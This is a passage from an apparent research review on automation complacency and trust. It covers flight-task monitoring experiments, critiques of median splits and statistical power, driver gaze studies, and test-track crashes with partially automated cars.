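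The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. From the second block onwards, people with varying automation caught significantly more failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. When the automation stopped working, the constant group improved but never caught up. Both groups had detected faults about equally well when monitoring the gauges by hand. They also did equally well at tracking and fuel management during the experiment, so the varying group had not caught more failures by neglecting its other tasks.

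The researchers expected this result because of psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment": someone who meets a device that behaves the same way every time forms a view of it early and stops reconsidering it. Consistency would then matter more than quality. The results fit this idea, since people whose automation missed seven faults in every block did no better than people whose automation missed two. However, these subgroups were small, and Merritt and colleagues cite another study from 1993 in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable.

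It is less certain that the missed failures show complacency. The researchers recorded key presses, not eye movements, so Moray and Inagaki's objection to inferring complacency from misses applies. The researchers had also told participants to supervise the automation but focus on tracking and fuel management because the gauges were automated, so anyone who neglected the gauges was partly following instructions. A later eye-tracking study from 2005, which Merritt's team cites, gives some support to the original interpretation. Operators who missed automation errors looked less at the automated display than operators who caught them.

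### When the gauges are the only task

Participants whose only task was to watch the gauges detected nearly 100% of failures, whether reliability was constant or varied (Prinzel, 2002, *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations*, a NASA memorandum).

*The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes an earlier air traffic control simulation in which monitoring was also the only task. The automated aid failed twice during a two-hour session. People responded more slowly to the first failure than to the second, which is the opposite of what growing complacency would produce.

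Parasuraman's team concluded that boredom and complacency are distinct, since watching gauges alone should have been the more boring condition. Prinzel objects that they measured neither boredom nor workload, and cites other research in which people found long, uneventful monitoring both boring and demanding. If complacency requires competing tasks, a driver who only has to watch the road should supervise well, and the danger comes mainly from phones and other distractions. If boredom can also cause complacency, a quiet motorway is a risk even for an undistracted driver.

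### Complacency scores and missed failures

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, gave the flight task to 24 non-pilots, who also completed the complacency scale, a measure of extraversion, and a checklist of how energetic they felt. Extraversion was unrelated to how many failures they caught. With constant automation, people who felt energetic caught more failures at first. Among people with high complacency scores, those with higher scores tended to catch fewer failures (correlation of −0.42).

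The researchers called the relationship modest, and the evidence for it is weak. If the high scorers were half of the sample, the correlation comes from only 12 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.80 to +0.20. Such a correlation among high scorers alone is also odd, because their scores vary less than those of the whole sample, which normally makes a correlation smaller. If the relationship were the same at all levels of the scale, −0.42 in the upper half would imply about −0.6 across the whole sample, which is not modest. Either complacency potential matters only above a certain level, or the result is partly luck.

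Prinzel's NASA memorandum reports a stronger result. Forty people did the flight task with constant or varying reliability. They completed the 1993 scale and two other questionnaires, on proneness to boredom and on "cognitive failure" (everyday lapses such as forgetting things). Prinzel compared people with high and low complacency scores, but his account of the experiment does not state how he divided them. He measured performance with A′, which combines the failures people caught with their false alarms and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect score.

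High scorers with constant-reliability automation did significantly worse than everyone else. When reliability varied, high and low scorers did about equally well. This fits the original theory that complacency potential leads to complacent behaviour only in combination with other conditions. The effect was also large. Based on the reported F value of 11.49, the combination of score and reliability accounted for a little under a quarter of the variance in A′ that the other effects left unexplained.

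Prinzel's other results cast doubt on his conclusion that the scale had identified the people who would trust the automation and rely on it too much. The high scorers had almost twice as much tracking error as the low scorers (30.15 compared with 15.98). If they had neglected the gauges because they trusted the automation, they should have had more attention left for tracking. They also rated the workload as higher and were much more prone to boredom. They may have found it harder to do three tasks at once, or made less effort.

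This experiment probably appears in the literature more than once. Prinzel (2001) is a NASA report titled *Examination of automation-induced complacency and individual difference variates*. DeVries's master's thesis from the same year, *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*, examined the same three traits and also concluded that personality affects who becomes complacent. *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021) lists DeVries and two members of the thesis committee as Prinzel's co-authors. If these publications report the same experiment, treating them as separate confirmations would count the same 40 people more than once.

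### What a median split does

Researchers often split a sample at its median questionnaire score into high and low scorers. Suppose the median on the 1993 complacency scale is 57.5, close to the average in the original student sample. A student with 58 points would then be grouped with a student who has 75, but not with one who has 57. The student with 57 would count as a low scorer despite having a favourable view of automation, because the neutral total is 48.

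With the scale's retest correlation of 0.87, about 16% of people would also cross the median, and so change groups, if they took the questionnaire again.

The main problem with a median split is that it discards information. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the split reduces a correlation to about 80% of its size, so 0.30 becomes 0.24. In a study of 40 people, this lowers the chance of finding a significant result from about 47% to 32%, roughly the same as testing only 25 people without the split. A null result after a median split is therefore weak evidence that the questionnaire doesn't work.

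A significant result after a split also calls for caution. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size, and researchers who can choose the dividing line have several chances to find an effect. Leaving out the middle of the sample also inflates the result. If researchers compare only the top and bottom quarters, an underlying correlation of 0.30 looks like about 0.37.

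The same arithmetic casts doubt on one of Prinzel's figures. His high and low scorers differed in boredom proneness by an amount equivalent to a correlation of about 0.80. A median split of normally distributed scores would be expected to produce a value that high only if the boredom questionnaire and the complacency scale ranked everyone in exactly the same order. Two questionnaires with such different content are very unlikely to agree that closely. The groups may have come from the extremes of a larger sample, or this sample may have been unusual. In either case, the difference between high and low scorers in an ordinary group is probably smaller.

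Prinzel did use a median split in his study of self-efficacy, which is people's confidence in their ability to do a task. He divided 30 people, most of them training for a private pilot's licence, by their confidence in monitoring. The less confident half had an average A′ of 0.74, compared with 0.89 for the more confident half. If nobody made false alarms, the less confident half would have caught about 48% of the failures and the more confident half about 78%. As in the complacency study, one combination did worse than all the others, here low confidence with constant automation.

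Prinzel also made the tasks harder in some sessions and let participants hand the tracking task to the automation. In the hard sessions, 87% of the less confident people and none of the more confident people did so. The less confident group then performed better. Handing over one task may have freed them to monitor another, so greater reliance on automation can go with better supervision. However, the reported F value for the overall difference between the groups implies that they were nearly six standard deviations apart. Differences that large are extremely rare in personality research, so the results need independent replication.

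### Luggage screening and medical images

In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation*, Pop, Shrewsbury and Durso (2015) had 225 people search 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automated aid whose reliability varied. The researchers measured how far participants expected automation to be trustworthy, then asked how much they trusted this aid and how reliable it seemed.

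People with high expectations were more sensitive to both increases and decreases in the aid's reliability, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a trusting disposition makes people overlook failures. This difference disappeared when the researchers manipulated what people believed had caused the aid's errors. *Individual differences in the calibration of trust in automation* (Pop, 2013), a thesis on the same task with 176 people, traced the difference to people who blamed errors on the situation rather than the automation. For example, someone who believes that the aid makes more errors on cluttered bags can learn when to rely on it. However, the finding concerns trust, and people who adjust their trust accurately can still miss a weapon.

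In *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, a dissertation on a medical screening task, Hass (2019) found that personality and other characteristics predicted people's attitudes to automation, measured partly with the trust items from the 1993 complacency scale. The same characteristics did not significantly predict whether people used the automation. Using an aid is different from monitoring it, but the result fits the expected pattern, in which questionnaires predict answers to other questionnaires better than they predict behaviour.

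Trust in the particular system may be a better predictor. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested whether people flying a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring highly reliable displays would notice a single failure over three sessions. According to Merritt and colleagues, people who trusted the system more monitored it less effectively. That trust could have come from a general disposition or from hours of watching the displays work.

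The flight-task and luggage experiments predate the Monitoring scale, so their results are not evidence for or against it. Merritt's team recommend giving people both it and the 1993 scale in the same behavioural study to find out whether the newer one adds anything.

### Applying the results to driving

In the flight task, everyone must do the same extra work, whereas a driver can choose whether to take on a second task. People who see little need to monitor may be the ones who pick up a phone, but this difference disappears when an experimenter assigns the second task. A questionnaire could therefore be more useful in a car than in the laboratory.

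Another experiment in the 1992 report is closer to lane centring. Six people let the computer do the tracking, and the target occasionally drifted slowly off centre. Afterwards, they reported noticing about half of the drifts. But they were also managing fuel and monitoring gauges without automation, and missing a drift had no consequences.

In the flight task, even the better automation missed a fault every five minutes on average, far more often than most drivers would tolerate. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could still be a problem with automation that is 99% to 100% reliable, but they did not test this. A commuter whose car handles the same motorway without trouble every day experiences something similar to the constant condition, but with far fewer reminders that the system can fail.

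Rare failures also make it harder to test a questionnaire. A participant whose automation has the higher constant reliability faces 20 failures in the first ten blocks, which gives a fairly precise detection rate. Many driving experiments can include only one or two failures. For example, people's true chances of catching a failure might average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and a questionnaire might correlate at 0.30 with those chances. Its expected correlation with the observed results would then be about 0.27 if each person faced 20 failures, but only 0.12 if each person faced one. The questionnaire could therefore appear to predict detection in the flight task but not in a driving experiment, even if it were equally related to people's true chances in both.

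In the flight task, the green light stays on when the automation fails. This is realistic, since a lane-centring system can let the car drift out of its lane while the dashboard still shows the system as active. But a missed fault on the gauges disappears after ten seconds and harms nobody, so participants have little reason to keep checking. Drivers have much more at stake and may have only a second or two to respond.

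Most participants in these experiments were not professional pilots. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency occurs in experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it, so experienced drivers are probably susceptible too. It is less clear whether the same questionnaire would identify the complacent ones, because people who have owned a partially automated car for years may answer general questions about automation with that car in mind.

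## Where drivers look in simulators, and whether trust scores predict it

In most of the flight-task experiments, researchers had to infer monitoring from key presses. Researchers who use driving simulators often record where drivers look instead, which shows how closely they are watching before anything goes wrong. Simulators also make drivers easy to compare, because everyone meets the same traffic. But drivers know they can't be hurt in a simulator, so they may look away more than they would on a real road.

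### From eye movements to a measure of monitoring

An eye tracker, or a person coding video frame by frame, notes where a driver is looking many times a second. Researchers divide the driver's view into areas of interest, such as the road ahead, the mirrors, the instrument panel and a tablet. An unbroken look at one area is a glance, and the glances yield several measures:

- Glance frequency is how often the driver looks at an area, for example six times a minute.
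- Glance duration is how long a look lasts. Some researchers report the average, and others the longest glance away from the road.
- Share of time is the percentage of the drive that the driver spends looking at an area.
- Gaze dispersion is how widely the eyes move, horizontally and vertically. Louw and Merat (2017), in *Are you in the loop?*, used it to compare drivers' attention in manual and Level 2 driving as they approached a critical event.

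Drivers can score the same on one of these measures and differently on another. Suppose two drivers travelling at 130 km/h each spend 20 seconds out of a minute looking at a phone. The first takes ten looks of two seconds each, and the second takes two looks of ten seconds each. Both have their eyes on the road 67% of the time, but the second driver travels about 360 metres without seeing the road during each look.

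Glance frequency can be a misleading measure of monitoring. If a driver is mostly looking at a game, more glances at the road mean more monitoring. But a driver who watches the road for a whole minute without looking away makes only one glance, and would appear to be monitoring very little.

Researchers also have to decide whether looking at a given area counts as monitoring. A driver looking at the instrument panel may be checking that lane centring is still on, while one looking at a touchscreen may be checking the system or playing a card game. *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025) reports that people with higher trust looked at in-vehicle displays sooner, more often and for longer, especially at areas related to a tablet. This could be better or worse supervision, depending on what the displays were showing.

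Gaze is better evidence that a driver wasn't monitoring the traffic than that they were, because people can look without attending. A driver who looked at a phone for ten seconds had little chance of reading the traffic, but one who faced the road may have been thinking about work.

### When drivers may look away

In the best-known study of trust and gaze in automated cars, *Keep your scanners peeled*, Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2016) recorded the eye movements of 35 people doing a visually demanding side task during highly automated driving. "Highly automated" usually means that the system lets drivers look away. People who reported more trust tended to check the automation less often during the side task. Drivers whose trust increased over the session also tended to check less as it went on.

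Hergeth and colleagues compared dispositional, situational and learned trust as correlates of gaze. They describe the relationship between trust and gaze as consistent overall, but in their summary they do not attribute it to disposition in particular. The result for increasing trust can hardly reflect disposition, since a stable tendency does not change within one session, and the drivers were learning about this system or getting used to the situation.

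In *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers’ behaviour*, Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022) gave 90 people a trust questionnaire, then compared the 20 most trusting and the 20 least trusting in a simulator. The simulated car had Level 4 automation and drove itself along a motorway at up to 130 km/h for half an hour. Drivers could read, text, listen to the radio or play games on a tablet, but they could not take over. The car braked hard after ten minutes and again after twenty, once for roadworks and once behind a slow truck. A sound and a symbol announced each event five seconds beforehand.

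Distrustful drivers spent 43.4% of the time watching the driving environment, including the mirrors and instruments, compared with 28.3% for trustful drivers. Both groups looked at it about equally often, so the trustful drivers' looks were shorter. Trustful drivers also spent more time looking at side activities (62.8% compared with 50%), but that difference was not statistically significant.

Across both groups, drivers used their phones for 33.6% of the time, used the tablet for 17%, and read for 14.2%. They only monitored for 21.9% of the time. This figure is lower than either group's share of time looking at the driving environment because a driver who looked up from a magazine still counted as reading. One driver in each group did no side activity for the whole half-hour.

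Manchon's team also report that distrustful drivers were less likely to read or use the radio. They used a chi-squared test, which assumes independent observations, but the same driver could use a phone, a magazine and the radio within one half-hour. The finding is therefore more useful as a description than as a significance test.

Both groups' looking behaviour changed similarly during the drive. The number of glances at the driving environment fell by 28%, mainly between the first ten minutes and the second, and the share of time spent looking at it fell over the same period before levelling off. The number of glances at side activities fell by 20%, but later in the drive. Drivers shifted their gaze less often and looked at each thing for longer. Manchon and colleagues suggest that growing trust or getting used to the simulator could explain these changes. The hard braking temporarily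 drew drivers' eyes back to the driving environment.

Trust rose by 0.77 points on the six-point scale among the distrustful drivers and by 0.08 among the trustful ones, so the gap narrowed but did not close. Some of the narrowing may be regression to the mean, since people chosen for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average the next time, even if nothing has changed. If regression affected both groups equally, the half-hour of driving could have raised trust by about 0.43 points in each, with regression adding about 0.34 points in the distrustful group and subtracting about as much in the trustful one.

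#### Why this is not a test of dispositional trust

Participants read a short description of a Level 4 system and then answered a questionnaire about a car with such a system. Their scores therefore measure initial trust in automated driving, which depends only partly on disposition.

One of the nine items also overlaps with the outcome: "Rather than monitoring the driving environment, I could focus on other activities confidently." People who agree with this are predicting the behaviour that the researchers then recorded. It was also the item most closely related to the scale's common factor in an exploratory factor analysis. The questionnaire may therefore have predicted gaze partly because it included an item about monitoring. If so, that is encouraging for the AICP-R's Monitoring scale, which is almost entirely about monitoring, but we can't tell from the total score how much this one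 item contributed.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The difference in time spent watching the driving environment corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between group and gaze. The experiment left out people with mid-range trust scores, so the correlation for ordinary drivers would be closer to 0.26 if trust scores follow a normal distribution. Only 38 people had usable recordings, so anything from almost zero to about 0.5 is plausible.

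Gender complicates the comparison because 14 of the 20 distrustful drivers were women, and only six of the 20 trustful drivers were. In a statistical model that included both trust group and gender, women were less likely than men to be looking at the driving environment. If that difference is real, the uneven groups hid part of the effect of trust. But the estimate depends on six distrustful men and at most six trustful women, and Manchon's team found no gender difference in their other analyses.

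An experiment by Moritz Körber's team, which Manchon and colleagues cite, gives better evidence of cause and effect. The team manipulated people's trust with text or video about the automation, and those who received the trust-promoting version took longer glances at a side task. Initial trust can therefore influence where people look. A short introduction can also change how much a driver trusts a system, which leaves less for disposition to predict.

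Drivers in these experiments were allowed to look away. Trusting drivers did so more, but this was not complacency, because they did not neglect anything they were supposed to watch. In Manchon's simulator, watching the road had no practical use, since a driver who saw danger could do nothing about it. The people who watched anyway may have been nervous or curious. A trusting driver who reads during a Level 4 drive might still supervise a Level 2 system conscientiously.

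### When drivers must supervise

In a 2026 experiment at the Japan Automobile Research Institute, 55 drivers with no hands-on experience of Level 2 automation supervised a Level 2 system for 15 minutes. They sat in a complete car cabin on a moving platform. The researchers told them to monitor the system and be ready to take over, but gave them no side task, so their own thoughts were the main distraction.

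Before driving, each person heard one of three briefings lasting about five minutes. The basic briefing covered only the driver's duties, another explained how the system senses its surroundings, and the third focused on the conditions in which it might fail. Drivers rated their trust in the system from 0 to 100 on arrival, after the briefing, after a short practice drive and after the main drive.

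Average trust rose from about 54 to 68, whichever briefing people had heard. It had already reached 69 by the end of the practice drive, so a few minutes of watching the car steer raised trust more than the briefings did, and another 15 minutes did not raise it further.

After the main drive, drivers also estimated how much of the time they had been thinking about something other than driving. The average answer was about 32 on a scale from 0 to 100. Reported mind-wandering was higher among drivers whose trust had grown more (correlation 0.30, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.52).

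This is evidence about a change in trust, not a high level of trust. A driver who goes from 20 to 60 has gained more than one who goes from 80 to 90, but still trusts the system less. Drivers who started out sceptical had the most room to gain. The researchers report no corresponding correlation for the rating on arrival, which is the closest of the four to a disposition. They also collected the final trust rating and the mind-wandering estimate just after an emergency in which the driver had to take over, which could have affected both answers.

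The researchers calculated how consistently drivers looked back to the centre of the road after checking a mirror, and combined this with other measures into an index of structured scanning. Drivers who reported more mind-wandering had less structured scanning (correlation of −0.36). The researchers didn't report whether growth in trust was related to scanning. If mind-wandering were the only connection between trust growth and scanning, their expected correlation would be 0.30 × −0.36, or about −0.11.

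These gaze measures came from only 24 seconds of the drive, around the moment when another car cut in. Drivers looked at the centre of the road for about half of that time and also checked mirrors and displays, so a driver who looks at the road centre only half the time may be supervising properly. Neither scanning measure was significantly related to how fast drivers took over in the emergency.

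The briefings affected what drivers looked at more than how much they trusted the car. People taught how the sensors worked spent longer looking at the system's display than either of the other groups. They also took over faster than people told about the system's limits (median 2.1 versus 2.8 seconds), but not significantly faster than people given the basic briefing. Trust was similar in all three groups, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed this difference.

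In a Level 2 experiment, 28 students from Zhejiang University in China took a drive of about 40 minutes. While the car was driving itself, they could do sums on a tablet as a side task, but they had to watch for emergencies that the car might not handle. Two of the 24 emergencies would end in a crash if the driver never intervened, and each crash reduced the driver's pay. While the side task was running, participants spent about 65% of the time looking at the windscreen, windows, mirrors or steering wheel, which had a symbol showing whether the automation was on.

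The researchers measured the "big five" personality traits rather than dispositional trust. Students who scored higher on openness, which covers curiosity and a liking for new experiences, trusted the automation less (correlation of −0.53) and monitored it more. This suggests that a general trait can be related to how people supervise a Level 2 system. However, five traits and five outcomes make 25 correlations, and about one would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Openness was related to several outcomes, but those outcomes come from the same 28 people and may overlap, so the pattern needs to be tested in a new sample.

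The 65% is much higher than the shares in Manchon's simulator. One would expect this from drivers who have to supervise and lose money if they fail, but the tasks and areas of interest also differed.

Drivers who look in the right place may still not act early when the automation is in control. Dengbo He's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Supporting Anticipatory Driving in Automated Vehicles* (University of Toronto, 2020), studied whether drivers act on early signs of trouble, such as a slow vehicle far ahead. In a simulated car without automation, drivers who looked more at these cues were more likely to act before the problem developed. In a car with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, early action seemed to depend more on how much drivers relied on the automation than on how much they looked at the cues. A driver may see a slow vehicle, understand what will happen and leave the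 braking to the car.

The thesis also tested a display that showed what the automation could handle and when the driver needed to take over. Drivers with this display did less anticipatory driving, possibly because they relied on it to warn them. Distraction also reduced anticipatory driving, among both novice and experienced drivers. Measures of gaze and side-task engagement therefore capture part of supervision, but they may not show when a driver has decided to wait and see what the car does.

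The table shows what drivers had to do in the experiments that measured trust or personality.

| Experiment | Driver's role | What the questionnaires measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hergeth and colleagues | Work on a side task during highly automated driving | Dispositional, situational and learned trust | People with more trust checked the automation less often |
| Manchon and colleagues | Free to look away, and unable to take over | Initial trust in automated driving | Trustful drivers watched the driving environment less |
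| Japan Automobile Research Institute | Supervise throughout | Trust in the system, four times | Drivers whose trust grew more reported more mind-wandering |
| Zhejiang University students | Supervise, with sums on a tablet | Five personality traits, and trust after the drive | More open people trusted less and monitored more |

Only Hergeth's team measured dispositional trust, and their drivers were not in the Level 2 role. The Manchon, Japanese and Chinese experiments included neither a complacency scale nor a scale of general propensity to trust machines. The two of these that required supervision therefore do not directly test whether such a scale predicts where a supervising driver looks.

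### When the system creates the trust

Some of the strongest links between trust and gaze come from experiments that were not designed to study disposition. Walker, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, report a strong relationship in simulated automated driving. The more people trusted the car, the less they watched the road and the more attention they gave to a side task. Those who trusted it more also had lower electrodermal activity, a measure of how well the skin conducts electricity, which rises when people are tense and sweat more.

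*Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation* (Wang, 2018), a thesis that probably describes the same experiment, attributes the differences in trust to how well the simulated car drove. The car drove perfectly for some participants and poorly for others, and anyone would have good reason to trust the perfect car more and watch it less.

That design is good for testing whether gaze reflects trust in a system, but it can produce a correlation even if personality plays no part. Suppose that people with the perfect car score 1.5 within-group standard deviations higher on trust and 1.5 lower on monitoring than people with the poor car, and that trust and monitoring are uncorrelated within each group. If the groups are the same size, the correlation across all participants will still be about −0.36. A researcher interested in disposition would need to calculate the correlation separately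 for each car.

Gaze can also change more clearly than trust ratings do. *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*, from the German vehicle-testing organisation DEKRA, describes how people responded when an automated system made mistakes. After a false alarm, the share of time they spent looking at the traffic and the car's controls rose from 35% to around 44%. After a "silent error", in which the system gave no warning, it rose to 54%. The changes in their trust ratings were less clear.

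People may have become more careful without changing their general opinion of the system, or the ratings may have been too coarse to show the change. Either way, a single mistake by the car shifted monitoring by 9 or 10 percentage points, compared with the 15-point difference between Manchon's most and least trusting drivers. A questionnaire completed before the drive has to predict behaviour that can change this much in a few minutes.

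### How many drivers a study needs

Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a relationship of a given size. With 35 drivers and the usual 5% significance level, a study has 80% power only for correlations of about 0.46 or more. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 with the same power would require about 194 drivers.

Measurement error makes the task harder, and it affects the gaze recording as well as the questionnaire. If each has a reliability between 0 (all random error) and 1 (none), the expected correlation in the data is:

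observed correlation = true correlation × √(questionnaire reliability × gaze reliability)

Suppose the true correlation between trust and gaze is 0.30, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, and gaze during one short drive has a reliability of 0.5. The expected observed correlation is then 0.30 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.19. With 35 drivers, a correlation would have to be at least 0.33 to be significant, so a study would have only a 19% chance of detecting the relationship, and a significant result would overestimate it.

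Recording for longer can help as much as recruiting more people. If every stretch of driving is an equally good sample of a person's habits, a recording four times as long raises the reliability of the gaze measure from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected correlation then rises to 0.24, and the number of drivers needed for 80% power falls from about 215 to 134. In practice, drives only partly meet this condition, since Manchon's drivers looked around differently after the first ten minutes. A longer recording would capture settled habits better, but it might be a worse measure of how people supervise an unfamiliar car.

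Showing that one of Hergeth's three layers of trust predicts gaze better than another is even harder. Suppose that dispositional trust truly correlates with monitoring at −0.2, that learned trust correlates with it at −0.4, and that the two kinds of trust correlate with each other at 0.5. A study of 35 drivers would have about a 23% chance of detecting that learned trust is the better predictor, and reaching 80% would take about 175 drivers. The layers may therefore differ considerably even if a small study finds no significant difference between them.

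Manchon's result allows a rough estimate of how well a general trait would predict gaze. If initial trust correlates at 0.26 with gaze among ordinary drivers, dispositional trust correlates at 0.5 with initial trust, and dispositional trust affects gaze only through initial trust, then dispositional trust would correlate at about 0.13 with gaze. A study would need around 460 drivers to detect that correlation reliably. Selecting people with extreme questionnaire scores, as Manchon's team did, would reduce this to about 260 drivers in the simulator, but nearly 600 people would have to complete the questionnaire first.

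## Response to system failures in simulators and on test tracks

A driver who often looks away may never encounter a failure, and even one who watches the road may hit an obstacle that the car does not avoid. Researchers therefore stage failures in simulators and on closed tracks to see how supervising drivers respond. These experiments cover the last step from trait to response, but few include a questionnaire about general trust or complacency. More often, drivers rate their trust in the particular car, sometimes only after it has failed.

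### Unannounced failures and takeover requests

In *The automation effect*, a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Pipkorn (2020) separates events by whether the system prompts the driver. In a prompted event, the driver receives a takeover request, usually a sound and a message, to start driving. In a non-prompted event, drivers have to notice the problem, realise that the car won't deal with it, and act. The cause may be a fault or a limitation, such as an object that the system was never designed to detect, and these look the same to the driver.

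Complacency questionnaires largely measure how much watching people think running automation needs. A takeover request can alert drivers even when they aren't watching, so those who think little watching is needed may respond to a loud beep as quickly as anyone else.

Two track experiments in Pipkorn's thesis suggest that a prompt to take over can greatly affect whether drivers avoid a hazard. In one, drivers supervised an assisted driving system and met an obstacle without warning. A third of them responded late or not at all, and crashed. In the other, a system that needed no supervision issued a takeover request shortly before the hazard came into view. Every driver took control and avoided it, and they drove about as well as after a period of manual driving. The driver's role also differed between the experiments, so the prompt may not fully explain the different outcomes.

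Drivers' characteristics may predict little about how quickly they take over, even when the car prompts them and the test is repeated many times. In *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions* (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), 57 people each responded to nine takeover requests in a simulated Level 3 car. Thirteen characteristics, including age, driving experience, attitude to risk and trust in the system, together explained about 1% of the variation in takeover time. Drivers' sense of how much capacity they had to spare explained 13%, but they rated it just after each takeover, when they knew how it had gone. They also rated their trust after the last takeover, so the 1% is not based purely on characteristics measured beforehand.

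Researchers usually report whether the driver intervenes, how quickly, and whether the car hits something. Response time depends on when the clock starts. In one track scenario, drivers could see an obstacle 14 seconds before reaching it, but another car then hid it until about three seconds before. A driver who steered one second after it reappeared had a response time of one second measured from that point, or 12 seconds measured from when it was first visible. Drivers who never intervene have no response time at all. Leaving them out makes a group look faster than it was, and assigning them the longest possible time treats a driver who decided not to act as a slow one. Crashes are easier to count, but a driver who stops just short of the obstacle gets the same score as one who brakes early.

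### Crashes with eyes on the road

In three test-track experiments published in 2018, 106 Volvo Cars employees each supervised a car that steered itself and kept its distance from the car in front at up to 70 km/h. None of them worked on developing automated driving. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal a stationary balloon car or a full garbage bag.

In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but asked them to supervise it. Eleven looked away from the road ahead for more than eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle, a balloon car, appeared. Six drivers steered around it, but only one did so before the test car began to brake by itself.

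In the other two experiments, the test car did not brake for the obstacle. Drivers received clearer instructions, and the car reminded them to look at the road if they looked away too much. Some also received reminders to keep their hands on the steering wheel.

| Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Two-page manual stressing the duty to supervise | Eyes | 5 (31%) |
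| 30 | Training on the system's limits, with videos | Eyes | 7 (23%) |
| 30 | The same training | Eyes and hands | 9 (30%) |

Of these 76 drivers, 21 crashed. The reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, they spent 93% of the time looking ahead, compared with 76% in the first experiment. The five who crashed after reading the manual looked ahead for the whole of the last five seconds. Many of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to avoid the obstacle, or had realised too late that it wouldn't, though several of them would have been judged good supervisors from their gaze alone.

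Still, among the 60 drivers with training, 38% of those who crashed glanced away from the road at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. Watching the road seems to have helped, but it did not always prevent a crash. Between seeing a hazard and acting on it, drivers also have to judge whether the car will deal with it. A questionnaire about how often people watch automation may not measure that judgment, while one about whether they expect automation to be flawless comes closer to doing so.

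Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not reduce crashes. Nine of 30 drivers crashed with the requirement and seven of 30 without it. Seven of the nine had their hands on the wheel in the 15 seconds before the crash. The groups were small, so the results are compatible with anything from a 16-percentage-point reduction in the crash rate to a 29-point increase. Pipkorn also concludes that drivers with a hands-on requirement crashed as often and steered no earlier. Her experiment probably includes some of the same drives, since the scenario and research project match, so the two reports are not independent confirmation.

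#### When drivers rated their trust

Drivers who crashed gave an average rating of 6.24 out of 7 for how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation, compared with 3.84 for the other drivers (the scale started at 1). This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5 between trust and crashing, which is very large for a correlation between a trust rating and a single event.

However, the drivers gave these ratings after the event. Those who hit the garbage bag without braking may have concluded that they must have trusted the car, while those who steered around it had seen that the car would not, and may have remembered trusting it less than they did. Average trust was about 6 in the first experiment, where the car stopped by itself, which is consistent with the ratings partly reflecting what had just happened. But those drivers had also heard that the car could drive itself, so they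 may well have trusted it more from the start.

Many drivers who did not crash also gave high ratings. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 2.09, about what an even spread across the whole scale would produce. With an even spread, around 15 of these 55 drivers would have given a 6 or a 7. Using high ratings to identify drivers likely to crash would therefore have picked out nearly as many who did not crash as who did.

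The researchers did not report a trust rating from before the drive or any measure of general trust. The result therefore supports a link between crashing and what drivers expected of this car, but leaves open whether their disposition contributed. Some drivers also pointed out that this was a controlled test in which hitting the target was probably harmless, and two of the five who crashed after reading the manual had decided not to intervene. They might have braked on a public road.

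Pipkorn cites other experiments, by Payre and colleagues (2016) and Körber and colleagues (2018), as evidence that people with higher trust respond more slowly and have more collisions. In Körber's experiment, the introduction to the system shaped people's trust, so the result concerns initial trust rather than a stable disposition.

### The seconds before a crash

A simulator experiment at the University of Leeds shows in more detail how gaze is related to crashes. In *Were they in the loop during automated driving?*, Louw, Madigan and colleagues (2017) had 75 drivers supervise a Level 2 system on a motorway for about 20 minutes. Six times, a flashing yellow symbol indicated that the automation was "uncertain". Drivers had to decide for themselves whether to intervene, because the symbol was not a takeover request. In four of these events, the car ahead then sped up or changed lanes, and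 drivers did not need to intervene. In the second and sixth events, it braked hard three seconds after the alert, and drivers who did not take over would hit it.

Before each alert, the researchers varied how much drivers knew about the traffic. One group had a clear view and no other task. Others had light fog, heavy fog that hid the road completely, heavy fog with a quiz, or a clear view with a memory task. The fog lifted when the alert began.

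Nineteen drivers crashed in the first critical event. In the first two seconds after the alert, only 51% of their fixations were on the centre of the road, compared with 70.5% in the first second and 84% in the next for drivers who avoided a crash. In the third second, the share rose to 97% for the drivers who crashed and fell to 71% for the others. The drivers who crashed looked at the car ahead about a second or two later than the others, and then stared at it. Averaging over all three seconds would have hidden most of this difference.

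Louw and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have trusted the system too much, or may have been surprised and overloaded by the event. They did not report a trust questionnaire, so these explanations cannot be separated using their data. The experiment is also poor evidence of how drivers supervise by choice, since the researchers used fog to control who could see the road. In the heavy fog group without a quiz, 7 of the 15 drivers crashed, compared with 5 of the 15 who had a clear view and no other task. The differences between groups were not statistically significant.

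### Trust in people and slower braking

Of these experiments, the one in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* (Tang, Lu and You, 2026) comes closest to testing a trait. Its participants were 30 male students aged 18 to 26, who had held a licence for an average of 18 months and had never used driver assistance. Each used a desktop simulator with a steering wheel and pedals to complete 20 trials with full automation (Level 4), then 20 driving by hand, then 20 with partial automation.

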